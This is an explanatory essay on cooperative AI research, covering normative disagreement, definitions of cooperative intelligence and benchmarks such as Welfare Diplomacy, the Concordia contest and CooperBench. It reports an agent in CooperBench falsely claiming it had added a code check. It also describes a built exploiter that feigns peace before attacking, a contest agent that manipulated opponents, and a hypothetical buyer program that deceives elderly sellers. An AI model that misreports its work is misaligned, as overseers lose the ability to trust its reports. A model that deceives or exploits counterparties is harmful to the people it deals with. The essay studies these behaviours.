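Stastny and five co-authors, including Dafoe and Clifton, were writing from within the field. They asked what happens when two companies separately train AI systems to negotiate, each with its own reasonable idea of a fair deal, and the systems then have to negotiate with each other. They call a difference over which mutually beneficial result to choose "normative disagreement".

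In one example game, two people want to attend a concert together but have different tastes. In the symmetric version, Bach is worth 3 to the first person and 2 to the second, Stravinsky is worth 2 to the first and 3 to the second, and going separately is worth nothing to either. If they choose the concert by tossing a coin that both can see, each has an expected payoff of 2.5. The coin toss treats them equally without reducing their combined payoff, so it is optimal under any impartial welfare function.

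In the asymmetric version, Bach is worth 4 to one person and 1 to the other, while Stravinsky is worth 2 to each. Bach has the highest sum, Stravinsky is best for the worse-off person, and the coin toss, with expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, has the highest product. Each choice is therefore supported by a different principle, and two people who hold different principles may go to different concerts.

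Impartiality can still rule out some demands. Stastny and colleagues compare a result of 15 and 10 with one of 1 and 11. The second person would prefer to get 11, but an impartial judge doesn't care who gets which payoff, so the judge can swap 1 and 11 to get 11 and 1, which is worse than 15 and 10 for both people. This test doesn't rule out A, B or C in the earlier table, because none of them is worse than another for both people, even after swapping the payoffs.

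Stastny and colleagues used two kinds of learning agent in their experiments. LOLA learns while taking into account how its behaviour will change what the other agent learns. The other kind, a form of tit-for-tat, learns to maximise a chosen welfare function and punishes a partner it judges to be cheating. The agents played with the partners they had trained with, and then with agents from separate training runs. A pair got credit for doing well by any of the welfare functions in use, so its score did not depend on the researchers' idea of fairness.

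Agents that had trained separately still typically cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a similar game about collecting coins. In the repeated asymmetric concert game and an asymmetric coin game, agents did somewhat worse with partners they hadn't trained with if both had the same welfare function, and much worse if their welfare functions differed.

Some of this is expected, since two agents built to insist on different concerts will not go to the same one. The LOLA result is more informative because nobody gave those agents a welfare function. They learned different good outcomes in different training runs, and agents from different runs then failed to coordinate.

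The coin game also showed that an agent with a single idea of cooperation can mistake another idea of cooperation for cheating. The two agents could collect one coin only by stepping on it together, which produced the highest total payoff but benefited one of them more. A fairer arrangement let the other agent sometimes take a second coin alone. The tit-for-tat agents classified some of these moves as cheating and punished them, although the partner was following an impartial rule.

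To address this, Stastny and colleagues gave each tit-for-tat agent a list of acceptable welfare functions. If the partner seemed to be following a different welfare function, the agent drew again from its own list, and it punished only behavior that still looked like cheating. In the concert game, coordination then failed only when the two agents' lists had no welfare function in common.

But flexible agents are easy to exploit. An agent that accepts either the highest total or a more equal split will always end up with the equal split if its partner refuses everything else. Each principal therefore wants its own agent to be stubborn, and two stubborn agents may get nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* makes a related argument that even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could not have been sure of settling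 their crisis. On this view, the ability to solve such problems is largely separate from skill at bargaining.

The experiments involved two players in simple games, and each agent knew the other's payoffs exactly. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge is unrealistic, since people often have reasons to misstate what they want. According to the *Alignment Newsletter*, Clifton has proposed that agents first talk and agree on what game they are playing. They could lie at this stage too, so each would have to walk away if the other's account of the game differed too much from its own.

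The agents were assumed to know each other's payoffs, so hidden preferences cannot explain why they failed when they followed different ideas of a good outcome. Knowing the situation and the set of agents, as Dafoe and colleagues' claim requires, was not enough to prevent this failure.

The Cooperative AI Foundation has since made parts of the paper required reading in its course. In the same course, the foundation says that settling on a formal definition of a cooperative agent is "tricky". Applicants for its grants on human cooperation must now state their assumptions about what counts as a beneficial outcome and how they define it.

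## What is cooperative intelligence?

Cooperation happens between agents on a particular occasion, while cooperative intelligence is an ability that an agent or group has from one occasion to the next. In a footnote, Dafoe and colleagues describe cooperation as a set of actions that benefits the agents, chosen when they could have ended up worse off. By this standard, two drivers who meet at a narrow bridge and both get across have cooperated, because they could have collided. If no worse outcome had been possible, they would have had no opportunity to cooperate.

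The drivers may have been lucky, though, and a skilful driver may still crash if the other is drunk. A single success or failure is therefore weak evidence about someone's cooperative intelligence. Dafoe and colleagues also contrast a narrow cooperative intelligence, which solves a few kinds of problem and fails when conditions change, with the general kind that lets people both settle personal disputes and negotiate arms control. A self-driving car that can travel in close convoy only with cars of its own brand would be near the narrow end of this range.

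The founding paper uses the term "cooperative intelligence" several times without defining it. Its introduction instead defines "social intelligence" as "the ability of groups to effectively cooperate to solve the problems they face". A group can have more of this ability than its members' skills would suggest. For example, a town of mediocre drivers may have fewer crashes than a town of excellent drivers if only the first town has good traffic lights.

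The individual and planner perspectives differ in method as well as aim. Researchers who want to help one agent usually study how it should act given how others will respond. Those who take the planner's perspective more often ask which rules or nudges would move the whole population to a better equilibrium. Dafoe and colleagues compare the planner's approach to statistical physics, where the behaviour of a gas matters more than the path of any one molecule. The methods don't always follow from the aims, since an individual may do best by proposing a new rule, and a planner may do best by helping individuals improve, for example by offering driving lessons.

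Dafoe and colleagues identify four capabilities needed for cooperation: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They connect the first three mainly with the individual perspective, and institutions with the planner's.

### Understanding and communication

In the founding paper's sense, an agent has understanding if its behaviour adequately takes into account the consequences of its actions, what others will do, or the beliefs and preferences that lead them to do it. For example, a self-driving car needs to judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car.

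Dafoe and colleagues illustrate a failure of understanding with a "one-sided assurance game". Two researchers, Row and Column, each choose between working on problem C and problem D. Row's payoff is listed first.

| | Column chooses C | Column chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses C | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| Row chooses D | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Column does better choosing C whatever Row does, getting 1 instead of 0 if Row chooses C, and 0.5 instead of 0 if Row chooses D. Row is happy with either problem as long as they work on it together. If Row knows Column's preferences, he predicts that Column will choose C and chooses it too, so both get 1.

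If Row doesn't know them, he has to guess. Let *p* be the probability Row assigns to Column choosing C. Row then expects *p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) from C and 1 − *p* from D, so C is better for him only if *p* is above 11/21, or about 52 per cent. If he thinks the chances are even, he expects 0.45 from C and 0.5 from D, so he chooses D. Column chooses C, so Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5. Both do worse than they could have, although neither was dishonest and Row's guess was sensible.

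Even a simple rule with no reasoning can show understanding. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. It works well because it invites cooperation, punishes defection, and forgives a partner who returns to cooperating. It is also easy for other players to figure out.

Agents usually need more understanding to start cooperating than to continue. They have already seen an existing arrangement work, but they have to imagine a new one together or find it by chance.

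More understanding can also end cooperation. Suppose two prisoners know that they will play exactly ten rounds. Neither has anything to lose by testifying in round ten, since there is no later round in which the other could punish it. If both know this, they have no reason to stay silent in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. To reason all the way back to round one, each prisoner needs about ten layers of knowledge about what the other knows. With fewer layers, they may still stay silent in the earlier rounds. A definition of cooperative intelligence as a set of helpful skills has to allow for cases like this, in which the pair that understands less does better.

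Even agents who know each other's payoffs may need to communicate. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 1 each if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 0 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets −1.2. Hunting the stag is therefore worth the risk only if a hunter is at least about 55 per cent sure that the other will hunt it too. If one says he will hunt the stag and the other believes him, the listener's best response is to hunt it too, which gives the speaker a reason to do what he said.

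Two hunters who coordinate by talking need enough common ground to understand each other's words. Scuba divers can use a small set of hand signals because they have few things to say and must avoid ambiguity. The speed of communication also matters. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process, and Washington and Moscow later installed a hotline. Dafoe and colleagues also count teaching as a key feature of cooperative intelligence, because an agent that can pass on what it knows makes many more joint gains possible.

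Talking helps less when interests conflict. In the game of Chicken, one driver may announce that he will go straight, but the other may pretend not to have heard. One remedy is a costly signal, an action that is too hard for a liar to copy. For example, an employer learns more from a good grade in a very hard course than from a student's own claim to be clever.

### Commitment and institutions

The two suspects in the prisoner's dilemma need commitment, a way to make promises or threats that others can believe, because talking isn't enough. Most buying and selling also depends on commitment. Without it, two strangers might abandon a sale that would benefit both, because the buyer may not pay or the seller may send faulty goods. Credit cards and consumer protection laws reduce this risk.

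A commitment device can penalize breaking a promise, as a contract can, or make breaking it impossible, as when an invading general burns his own boats. Row's commitment also has to be conditional, because if Row promised silence unconditionally, Column could testify and get a payoff of 5.

Conditional commitments are usually harder to construct, because an agent has to bind itself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. Dafoe and colleagues give as one example the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, an agreement among American states. Each member state promises its electoral votes to the presidential candidate who wins the national popular vote. The promise takes effect only when enough other states have made it, so no state risks acting alone.

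Institutions are the beliefs, norms and rules that shape what agents can do and what happens when they do it. They include conventions such as driving on the left, norms that people enforce by disapproval, and formal systems such as courts. In file-sharing networks, for instance, some people download without sharing, and if everyone did this there would be nothing to download. Users may start by refusing to share with them. The designers can then write the rule into the software by giving slower service to anyone who shares little.

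Institutions are an odd item on a list of capabilities because understanding, communicating and committing are things an agent can do, while an institution is something it operates under. The statement of aims for the 2020 workshop, which Dafoe and colleagues reprint, avoids this problem by listing "devising and negotiating suitable bargains and institutions", which an agent can be good at. The Cooperative AI Foundation's online course recommends the founding paper's chapter on capabilities to students who want to know which skills make up cooperative intelligence, but leaves out the part on institutions.

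Leaving institutions out makes sense if cooperative intelligence belongs to a single agent, but less sense if it belongs to a group. Dafoe and colleagues write of "humanity's general cooperative intelligence", and much of that depends on courts, markets and treaties, which would remain if any one person left.

### How the definition changed

The 2021 *Nature* commentary gave cooperative intelligence a clearer purpose. *AI Institute Member, Kate Larson* (2021), a University of Waterloo notice about the commentary, describes cooperative intelligence as a capability for promoting "mutually beneficial joint action". The Alignment Newsletter uses the same phrase for what AI systems should be able to promote, according to the commentary.

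"Mutually beneficial" rules out deals that raise joint welfare at one party's expense. "Promoting" includes helping to bring about a deal without being a party to it. A translation program that helps two companies reach an agreement could have cooperative intelligence even though it has no stake in the result.

The unfinished definition of cooperative intelligence on the Cooperative AI Foundation's website refers to the "skills required for promoting cooperation between humans, machines, or organisations". This wording may be out of date, since the same page still describes the foundation as new and has Latin filler text in place of descriptions of grants and competitions.

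The foundation's description names the parties but drops the requirement that they benefit, so what it covers depends on what "cooperation" means. Elsewhere on the page, the foundation describes cooperative *capabilities* as those that increase social welfare in a wide range of environments. The two descriptions don't match, since skill at organising a price-fixing ring fits only the first.

A fuller definition has circulated among the foundation's staff, in which cooperative intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, in many environments and with many kinds of partner. This improves on the website's wording in three ways. It includes the agent's own goals, so an agent that gives everything away doesn't qualify. It counts the welfare of people outside the deal. It also requires generality, which excludes the car that can only convoy with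 its own brand.

### Adding other agents to a measure of intelligence

The staff version closely resembles a well-known definition of intelligence in general. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. (Legg also gave Dafoe and colleagues advice on the founding paper.) Legg and Hutter turned the idea into a formula:

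Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, which the formula treats as a rule for choosing actions given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward can't exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
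- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so a simple environment has a low K.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment receives. An environment with a K of 3 has a weight of 1/8, and one with a K of 5 has a weight of 1/32.
- Υ(π) is the agent's intelligence, the weighted total of its expected rewards.

Suppose only those last two environments existed, and an agent's expected reward was 0.8 in the simpler one and 0.4 in the other. Its score would be 0.8/8 + 0.4/32 = 0.1125. Nobody can calculate the real score, because there is no general method for finding K, but the formula shows exactly what the definition includes.

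The environment can include other agents, such as an opponent in chess. But the formula counts only the agent's own reward, so the agent loses nothing by making others worse off.

To measure cooperative intelligence in the same way, a researcher would have to include what happens to the others. One way to write this is:

C(π) = Σ *w*(μ, σ) · W(V₁, V₂, …, Vₙ), summed over environments μ and partners σ

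Here σ stands for the partners' strategies and *w* for the weight of each combination of environment and partners. V₁ is the agent's own expected payoff, and V₂ to Vₙ are the payoffs of everyone else who counts. W is a welfare function that combines them into one number. The researcher has to choose the partners, the people who count, and the welfare function. Reasonable people disagree about welfare functions even for two players.

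A small example shows how much these choices matter. Three agents play a long repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. One always testifies, one always stays silent, and one plays tit-for-tat. Each meets partners who use the same three strategies. The table gives the payoffs per round, with the agent's own first, and leaves out the opening round.

| Agent | Partner always silent | Partner always testifies | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Own average | Average of the pair's total |
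|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always testifies | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2.33 | 3 |
| Always silent | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 2 | 5.67 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

If only the agent's own payoff counts, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, an agent that always testifies ties with tit-for-tat. Without the tit-for-tat partner, the agent that always testifies wins by 3 to 2. If only the pair's total counts, the agent that always stays silent comes first, partly because it lets a cheating partner gain 5 per round by exploiting it.

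Few people would want that agent to act for them. *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's guide for grant applicants, separates cooperativeness from pure altruism for this reason. The foundation wants agents that bring about mutual benefit even when some of the others are trying to exploit them. Tit-for-tat fits that description best here. It does as well for itself as the agent that always testifies, and much better for the pair. But neither average alone puts it first, so a measure has to account for both.

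### Is it a capability or a disposition?

Suppose a program buys second-hand furniture for a dealer. It can work out what a seller wants, explain an offer clearly and keep to a contract. It finds deals that suit both sides when the sellers are professionals, who would notice a bad offer. It could also give a fair deal to elderly sellers who don't know what they own, but instead it tells them their valuable antiques are worthless and buys the furniture for almost nothing.

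The program has cooperative intelligence by the *Nature* commentary's definition, because it can promote mutually beneficial action, and by the Cooperative AI Foundation's published definition, because it has the skills. Both definitions describe a capability, meaning what an agent can do, whereas the program's habit of cheating people is a disposition, or propensity, meaning what an agent tends to do. Cecilia Tilli draws this distinction in the foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, noting that being able to deceive is different from tending to deceive.

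The staff version is ambiguous. If "ability" means what the program could do, the program qualifies, since it could make money for its owner while treating everyone fairly. But the program doesn't meet the definition when it deals with any elderly seller if the definition describes how it usually achieves its goals.

The resemblance to Legg and Hutter's definition supports the reading based on what the program does. In their formula, an agent's score is the reward it gets from the environment, so an agent that could earn a reward but ignores it scores as badly as one that doesn't know how to earn it. This causes little trouble when the reward reflects the agent's own goals, which it usually wants to achieve. But when the score includes other people's welfare, a low score may mean that the agent couldn't help them or that it didn't care to, and these faults need different remedies. Better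 training in negotiation might help an incompetent program find fair deals, but it could also make the furniture buyer better at cheating.

A good benchmark score can be just as hard to interpret. A program might offer fair prices because it gives weight to fairness, or because it hasn't detected that some sellers don't know what their furniture is worth. Tilli warns that cooperation caused by a lack of strategic skill could be falsely reassuring, since it may disappear as the agent becomes more capable.

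Treating cooperative intelligence purely as a capability fits ordinary usage, in which an intelligent person can be dishonest. It also fits the founding paper, where Dafoe and colleagues take preferences as given and look for skills and rules that let agents cooperate anyway. They would mostly try to stop the furniture program by changing its situation, for example with a reputation system that warns sellers about it. But they also ask whether researchers could test the "coercive disposition" of AI agents, which suggests that they didn't expect capabilities alone to explain whether agents cooperate.

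More cooperative intelligence is not always good if the term means only skills, because an agent can use the same skills to threaten people. The Cooperative AI Foundation says its mission is to support research that improves the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI "for the benefit of all". Under the skills-only definition, most of the mission's moral content comes from that phrase, which would add little if the term already included a disposition to treat others well.

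In practice, the Cooperative AI Foundation now separates capabilities from dispositions. Its *Research Grants 2025* call gives high priority both to work on cooperation-relevant capabilities and to work on propensities. The accompanying guide, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, says the foundation is particularly likely to fund definitions that distinguish desirable from undesirable uses of a skill. The foundation's course introduces the difference between capabilities and dispositions in its opening unit. BlueDot Impact's online course still uses the older, combined meaning in its unit *Cooperative Intelligence*, which is subtitled "Capabilities and Dispositions".

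Tilli goes further and divides cooperative behaviour into more than twenty properties from a 2025 workshop. Some describe what an agent can do, such as communicating credibly, and others describe what it does, such as keeping commitments "even at a cost". She says that whether a property is desirable depends on the agent's other properties and on where people use the agent. For example, an agent that is quick to punish cheats may protect a good norm or a bad one.

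This is probably the better approach, because a researcher can report that the furniture program is highly skilled and inclined to cheat without deciding whether it is "cooperatively intelligent". But capability and disposition aren't fully independent. Sellers will accept payment next month from a buyer they know never breaks a promise, but not from one they know to be a cheat, however well the cheat negotiates. So a disposition to keep promises is also a capability when others can recognise it, because it lets the honest buyer make deals that the cheat can't.

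## How have researchers measured cooperative intelligence?

Since 2023, researchers trying to measure cooperative intelligence have chosen very different partners, payoffs and welfare functions, so an agent that does well on one test of cooperation may do badly on another.

### Welfare Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power of the early twentieth century. They use military units to capture places called supply centres, and the first player to hold 18 of them wins. Players can send each other private messages and form alliances, but these rarely last because the game normally has only one winner.

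*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changed three rules of the game Diplomacy. Each winter, a player earns welfare points equal to the number of supply centres she holds minus the number of units she keeps. The game ends after a fixed number of years. There is no winner, and each player tries to collect as many points as she can. A player with five supply centres and four units earns 1 point that winter. If she disbands three units, she earns 4, but her neighbours may then invade.

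Welfare Diplomacy's new rules make it possible to measure cooperation by its results. In ordinary Diplomacy, the seven players' payoffs add up to the same total however they play, but in Welfare Diplomacy everyone can gain if everyone disarms. Mukobi and colleagues describe cooperative capabilities as skills that help agents achieve the goals they share with others, and they treat high social welfare as the sign of those skills. This inference is easier to justify in the game than in real life, because the game affects only its players.

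The researchers wanted a test to meet three conditions. First, all the players should be able to do better by working together, and each should have good reason to do so. Second, skilled play should depend more on abilities that help everyone than on betrayal or deals at other players' expense. Third, players should disagree about which good outcome to choose, and risk ending up worse off if they can't agree.

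A proof on a simplified map supports the first condition. In it, at least six players each claim a neutral supply centre and later disband all their units in the same winter. This is an equilibrium for almost any choice of year, as long as the other players would retaliate against anyone who cheats. Everyone earns more if they disarm earlier, but a player who then cheats has time to rebuild an army and attack, so the others must be able to organise a joint response. The players therefore need more cooperative skill to reach the better outcomes.

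For the main experiments, Mukobi and colleagues had one language model play all seven powers, an arrangement called self-play. They scored each game by its Nash welfare, the product of the players' gains:

Nash welfare = u₁ × u₂ × … × u₇

Here u₁ is the first player's average welfare points per year, and so on. They then took the seventh root to return the result to the scale of a single player's points. If all seven players average 4 points, the score is 4. If six average 4.5 and the seventh averages 1, the total is still 28, but the score drops to about 3.6. If one player gets nothing, the score is 0 however well the others do. The score rewards equality as well as a high total.

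GPT-4 scored highest of the six models, and Claude Instant 1.2 scored lowest. Several models did no better than a player who moved at random. A random player can't negotiate or keep a promise, so players can get some of the welfare in this game without any cooperative skill.

A player might also get a high score by being peaceful among copies of itself. To check for this, Mukobi and colleagues built an "exploiter" that plays like the GPT-4 agent until the others have few units left or three years have passed. It then switches to a program trained on ordinary Diplomacy and seizes the others' supply centres, before disarming near the end to collect its points. Exploitability is the number of extra points per year a player gains by doing this instead of playing as a normal member of the group. If a player would average 4 points a year as a normal member and 6 as an exploiter, the group's exploitability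 is 2.

One exploiter could take advantage of the other six. Like the prisoner who always stays silent, the language models failed to defend themselves, and they went on disarming beside plainly aggressive neighbours. They also kept attributing peaceful motives to the exploiter long after it had begun attacking. Measured exploitability was lower with two exploiters, partly because the measure uses the gain of the less successful one and the two had to share what they captured.

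The two scores are more informative together than alone because Nash welfare measures how well a group does when nobody cheats, and exploitability measures how much a player could gain by cheating. The exploitability score is only a minimum, since a cleverer exploiter might gain more. Mukobi and colleagues could also run only five games per condition, and they wanted later studies to use more varied partners and find a way to distinguish cooperation from collusion.

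### The Concordia contest

A contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 tested agents with unfamiliar partners. It used Concordia, software in which language models act out stories much as people do in a tabletop role-playing game. Each agent describes in words the action it is attempting, and another language model, the Game Master, determines what happens.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's contest announcement, *Cooperative AI Contest*, used the definition of cooperative intelligence that includes social welfare. The report on the results, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025), used a slightly different definition. It started from Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, added a wide range of partners, and counted only goals that represent mutual gains, which leaves out anyone who isn't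 part of the deal.

The contest had five basic settings, which Smith and colleagues call substrates. They made many scenarios from each by varying the time, place and number of players.

| Substrate | What the players could gain together | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Pub Coordination | An evening at the same pub as their friends | They prefer different pubs, and a pub may close unexpectedly |
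| Haggling | A sale of fruit that suits both merchants | Each merchant wants a better price |
| Labor Collective Action | Higher wages, if enough workers strike | A worker who stays at work still gets paid |
| State Formation | An alliance of two villages against raiders | The elders also have to satisfy their own villagers |
| Reality Show | Good results in games such as the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken | Players can talk first, but may then do something else |

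The contest's designers wrote strategies for the strangers the agents would meet, known as the background population. Some were naively generous, some were stubborn, and some cooperated only if others did. In *resident* scenarios, copies of the tested agent were in the majority, with a few strangers among them. In *visitor* scenarios, the tested agent was in the minority.

The resident and visitor modes test different skills, so an agent could do well in one and badly in the other. Suppose four copies of an agent share a village with one selfish stranger. They succeed in resident mode if they cooperate with each other and don't let the stranger exploit them. Now suppose one agent arrives in a village where four strangers already cooperate in their own way, perhaps by taking turns. To succeed in visitor mode, the agent has to notice the custom and adopt it, even if it would have organised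 things differently.

### Counting cooperators

To score agents, Smith and colleagues sorted the strategies in each scenario into cooperative and non-cooperative ones. An agent's score is the share of players in the scenario who play jointly cooperative strategies. If four of five players do so, the score is 0.8.

Researchers who count cooperators instead of adding up payoffs don't have to choose between welfare rules. They don't have to decide, for example, whether one friend's pleasure at a favourite pub outweighs another's disappointment. Smith and colleagues give this as a reason for counting cooperators. But the designers still make a judgement about value when they decide in advance which strategies are cooperative. This is easy in the prisoner's dilemma but harder in a negotiation, where a merchant who holds out for a fair price may look much like one who is being greedy.

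The rule also gives a lone visitor little influence over its own score. If four strangers cooperate regardless of what the visitor does, it scores 0.8 for behaving badly and 1 for behaving well. The visitor can change its score by more than 0.2 only if the strangers respond to its behavior.

According to the paper's appendix, the contest instead ranks agents by their average returns, meaning how well they do for themselves. A language model assigns these returns based on what happened in the story. The foundation's announcement describes the same ranking. Smith and colleagues justify it by saying the scenarios are designed so that an agent has to cooperate skilfully to do well.

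The two rules, counting cooperators and counting returns, can disagree. Suppose five workers each earn 1 for a day's work and nothing for a day on strike. If at least three strike, all five get a pay rise worth 3. Three have already decided to strike. If a fourth joins them, she gets 3 and the share of cooperators is 0.8. If she goes to work, she still gets the pay rise, so her return is 4, but the share of cooperators falls to 0.6.

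Smith and colleagues acknowledge that agents had short-term reasons to defect, but say that defecting typically lowered both social welfare and the agent's own returns, as it might if the other workers noticed and gave up the strike. An agent's returns therefore indicate how cooperative it is only to the extent that the designers made free-riding unprofitable in every scenario. An earlier contest using Melting Pot, a set of simpler games for learning agents, depended on its designers in the same way. According to the rules AIcrowd published, its score was the average reward of the submitted agents, so gains to the background players didn't count.

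### What the contest found

The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. They all had to use the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so richer teams couldn't win by using a bigger one. The teams designed the code around the model, which might give the agent a memory or prompt it to consider what the others want.

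The teams practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 new ones. To make the scenarios comparable, Smith and colleagues rescaled the scores in each one from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best. If scores could range from 0 to 15, a 6 would become 0.4. The average across all agents was 0.426, which measures where their scores fell between the worst and best possible results, not how often they cooperated. The average was below 0.5 in most scenarios but close to 0.9 in one.

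Only five agents did clearly better than a baseline called the "rational agent". Most did about as well as the baseline or significantly worse, so most teams' ideas for encouraging cooperation had no measurable benefit.

Before the contest, the designers labelled each scenario with the skills they expected it to require. Average scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions, or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed most from the baseline in their skill at persuasion, while the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. The GPT-4 agents in Welfare Diplomacy had a similar weakness.

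The final round showed how much an agent's results depend on its partners. The five best entries and the rational agent played each other. MegaMind had ranked first against the background players. In the final round, it came last of the six by Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess, and fourth by three other methods. The winner had previously ranked fourth by Elo. Its designer had told it to look for common ground with the others while still considering its own expected profit.

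A ranking also creates conflict, because one entry can rise only if another falls. One team said its agent manipulated opponents' reasoning in what the team called a "zero-sum competitive environment", although the designers had built the scenarios around mutual gains. Another team's agent tried to detect copies of itself and cooperate with them. This could help in resident scenarios, where copies are in the majority, but the contest was meant to reward openness to strangers. That agent came 20th of 26, so the tactic doesn't seem to have worked well. Some participants complained that the ratings didn't always match their idea of cooperation.

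Smith and colleagues are cautious about the results. Several participants reported that their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, which suggests that the teams had fitted their designs too closely to those scenarios. Gemma 2 also sometimes failed to produce meaningful output, which would lower an agent's score regardless of how inclined it was to cooperate. The contest used only one model and 14 text-only scenarios, so it can't show how much better a stronger model would have done. Its scores don't describe today's frontier models, which are far more capable than Gemma 2.

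According to *Concordia Contest*, a later page by the Cooperative AI Foundation, the event's primary goal was to build a community of researchers who work on cooperation among language models. Finding out which designs cooperate best was secondary, so the contest could be useful even without useful numbers.

### Does the boss count?

In the strike scenario, Labor Collective Action, the characters include workers, a labour organiser and a boss who cuts wages. If enough workers strike, they pressure the boss to pay more. Smith and colleagues describe the higher wages as "benefiting all". That makes sense for the workers but not obviously for the boss, which is a harder problem than the choice of model.

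They don't specify whether the boss's payoff enters the score, and neither scoring rule they describe clearly includes it. If the score is the share of players who cooperate, it doesn't directly include anyone's payoff, so the boss's loss can't lower it. If the score is the agent's own return, a striking worker's score includes her wages but not the boss's profits, which would count only if the agent being tested played the boss.

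The omission could change how a strike is judged. Suppose five workers win a rise of 2 each, which costs the boss 10, and the strike also costs him 3 in lost sales. The workers' joint welfare rises by 10. If the boss is counted too, total welfare falls by 3, and the strike isn't a Pareto improvement either. One could still defend the strike on the grounds that the boss is richer and needs the money less, or that the wage cut was unfair. But those are arguments about welfare and justice, which Smith and colleagues hoped to avoid by counting cooperators.

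A benchmark can sometimes reasonably leave a group's losses out of the score. In State Formation, two villages ally against raiders, who presumably do worse if the alliance succeeds, but few people would want the raiders' losses deducted from the villages' score. The designers seem to have relied on common sense about whose side to take. Most readers will probably agree with them about the raiders, and many will agree about the workers. But the same scoring rule would also give full marks to five shopkeepers who agreed to raise their prices together.

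The foundation's definition refers to social welfare, so researchers using it would have to consider how the strike affected the boss, the customers and anyone else before calling it a success. The contest measured only how well agents take part in arrangements that the designers had already judged cooperative.

### Teamwork on a shared task

In 2026, some researchers used "cooperation" in a simpler sense, to mean teamwork between agents that share a task. Tests of this teamwork can show whether agents are competent partners, and success is much easier to check. Because the agents have no reason to cheat each other, these tests don't measure whether an agent would keep a promise when it could gain by breaking it.

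*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) defines cooperation as working together towards a shared goal, where an agent may also help another with things outside its own responsibility. It tests this with 652 programming tasks in which two agents each add a different feature to the same software. The agents work on separate copies and can't see each other's code, but they can send messages at any time. A program then merges their work and tests both features.

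The pair succeeds only if both features work, so an agent whose own feature works gets no credit if its partner's fails. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks on which the pair succeeds.

To separate cooperation from programming skill, Khatua and colleagues also gave both features to a single agent. Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, succeeded on about 25 per cent of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent working alone. The comparison is a little unfair to the pairs because a single agent can see both features and all the code, whereas two agents have to tell each other what they are doing. However, the paired agents could have asked each other for the information they lacked.

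In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30 per cent with four. Success would probably decline somewhat if each extra agent added another feature that could fail. If the agents succeeded or failed independently, the result for pairs would imply that each had an 83 per cent chance of success, so three agents would succeed on 57 per cent of tasks and four on 47 per cent. The actual success rates were lower, which supports the view that larger groups had more trouble coordinating.

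Agents used up to a fifth of their steps to communicate. This reduced the number of clashes when their code was merged, but it didn't significantly improve their success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use, so the software didn't work even though their edits fitted together.

Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures by hand to find the causes. In 42 per cent, an agent had been told what its partner was doing but acted as if it hadn't. In 32 per cent, an agent failed to do what it had promised. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check wasn't there. The remaining 26 per cent were failures of communication, such as ignoring a direct question. These causes roughly match understanding, commitment and communication, which Dafoe and colleagues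 listed as cooperative capabilities. The cases also show that an agent can break a commitment because it is unreliable, even when it has nothing to gain.

A score based on success can't distinguish a team that cooperates from one whose members succeed separately. Yang, Nourzad and colleagues (2026) tried to address this in *COOP²* by defining cooperation as a process in which agents communicate, plan and act to jointly satisfy a task's constraints. These constraints can specify when and where agents must act, how many must take part, or what must happen first. For example, a heavy block may move only if three agents push the same side at once, or agents may need to make a tool before mining iron. Researchers can then check which constraint a failing team didn't meet.

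Yang and colleagues tested teams in a game about gathering resources and making tools that limited both real time and moves. The table shows their results for GPT-5.4. A dependency violation occurs when agents try to collect something without the tools or earlier steps it requires, so lower numbers are better.

| GPT-5.4 team | No messages | A leader coordinates | Agents speak in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
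| Three agents, score | 809 | 267 | 182 |
| Three agents, dependency violations | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Six agents, score | 691 | 230 | 35 |
| Six agents, dependency violations | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Agents that talked made fewer of these mistakes but scored much lower, because they used up their time on discussion. Three silent agents made about 100 moves on average, while six agents speaking in turn made about 21. Scores varied widely across the five runs of each setting (the score of 809 has a standard deviation of 406), but the silent teams were ahead at both sizes. By contrast, the average score of a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, rose from 87 to 142 in teams of six when a leader coordinated them, though it did worse with a leader in teams of three.

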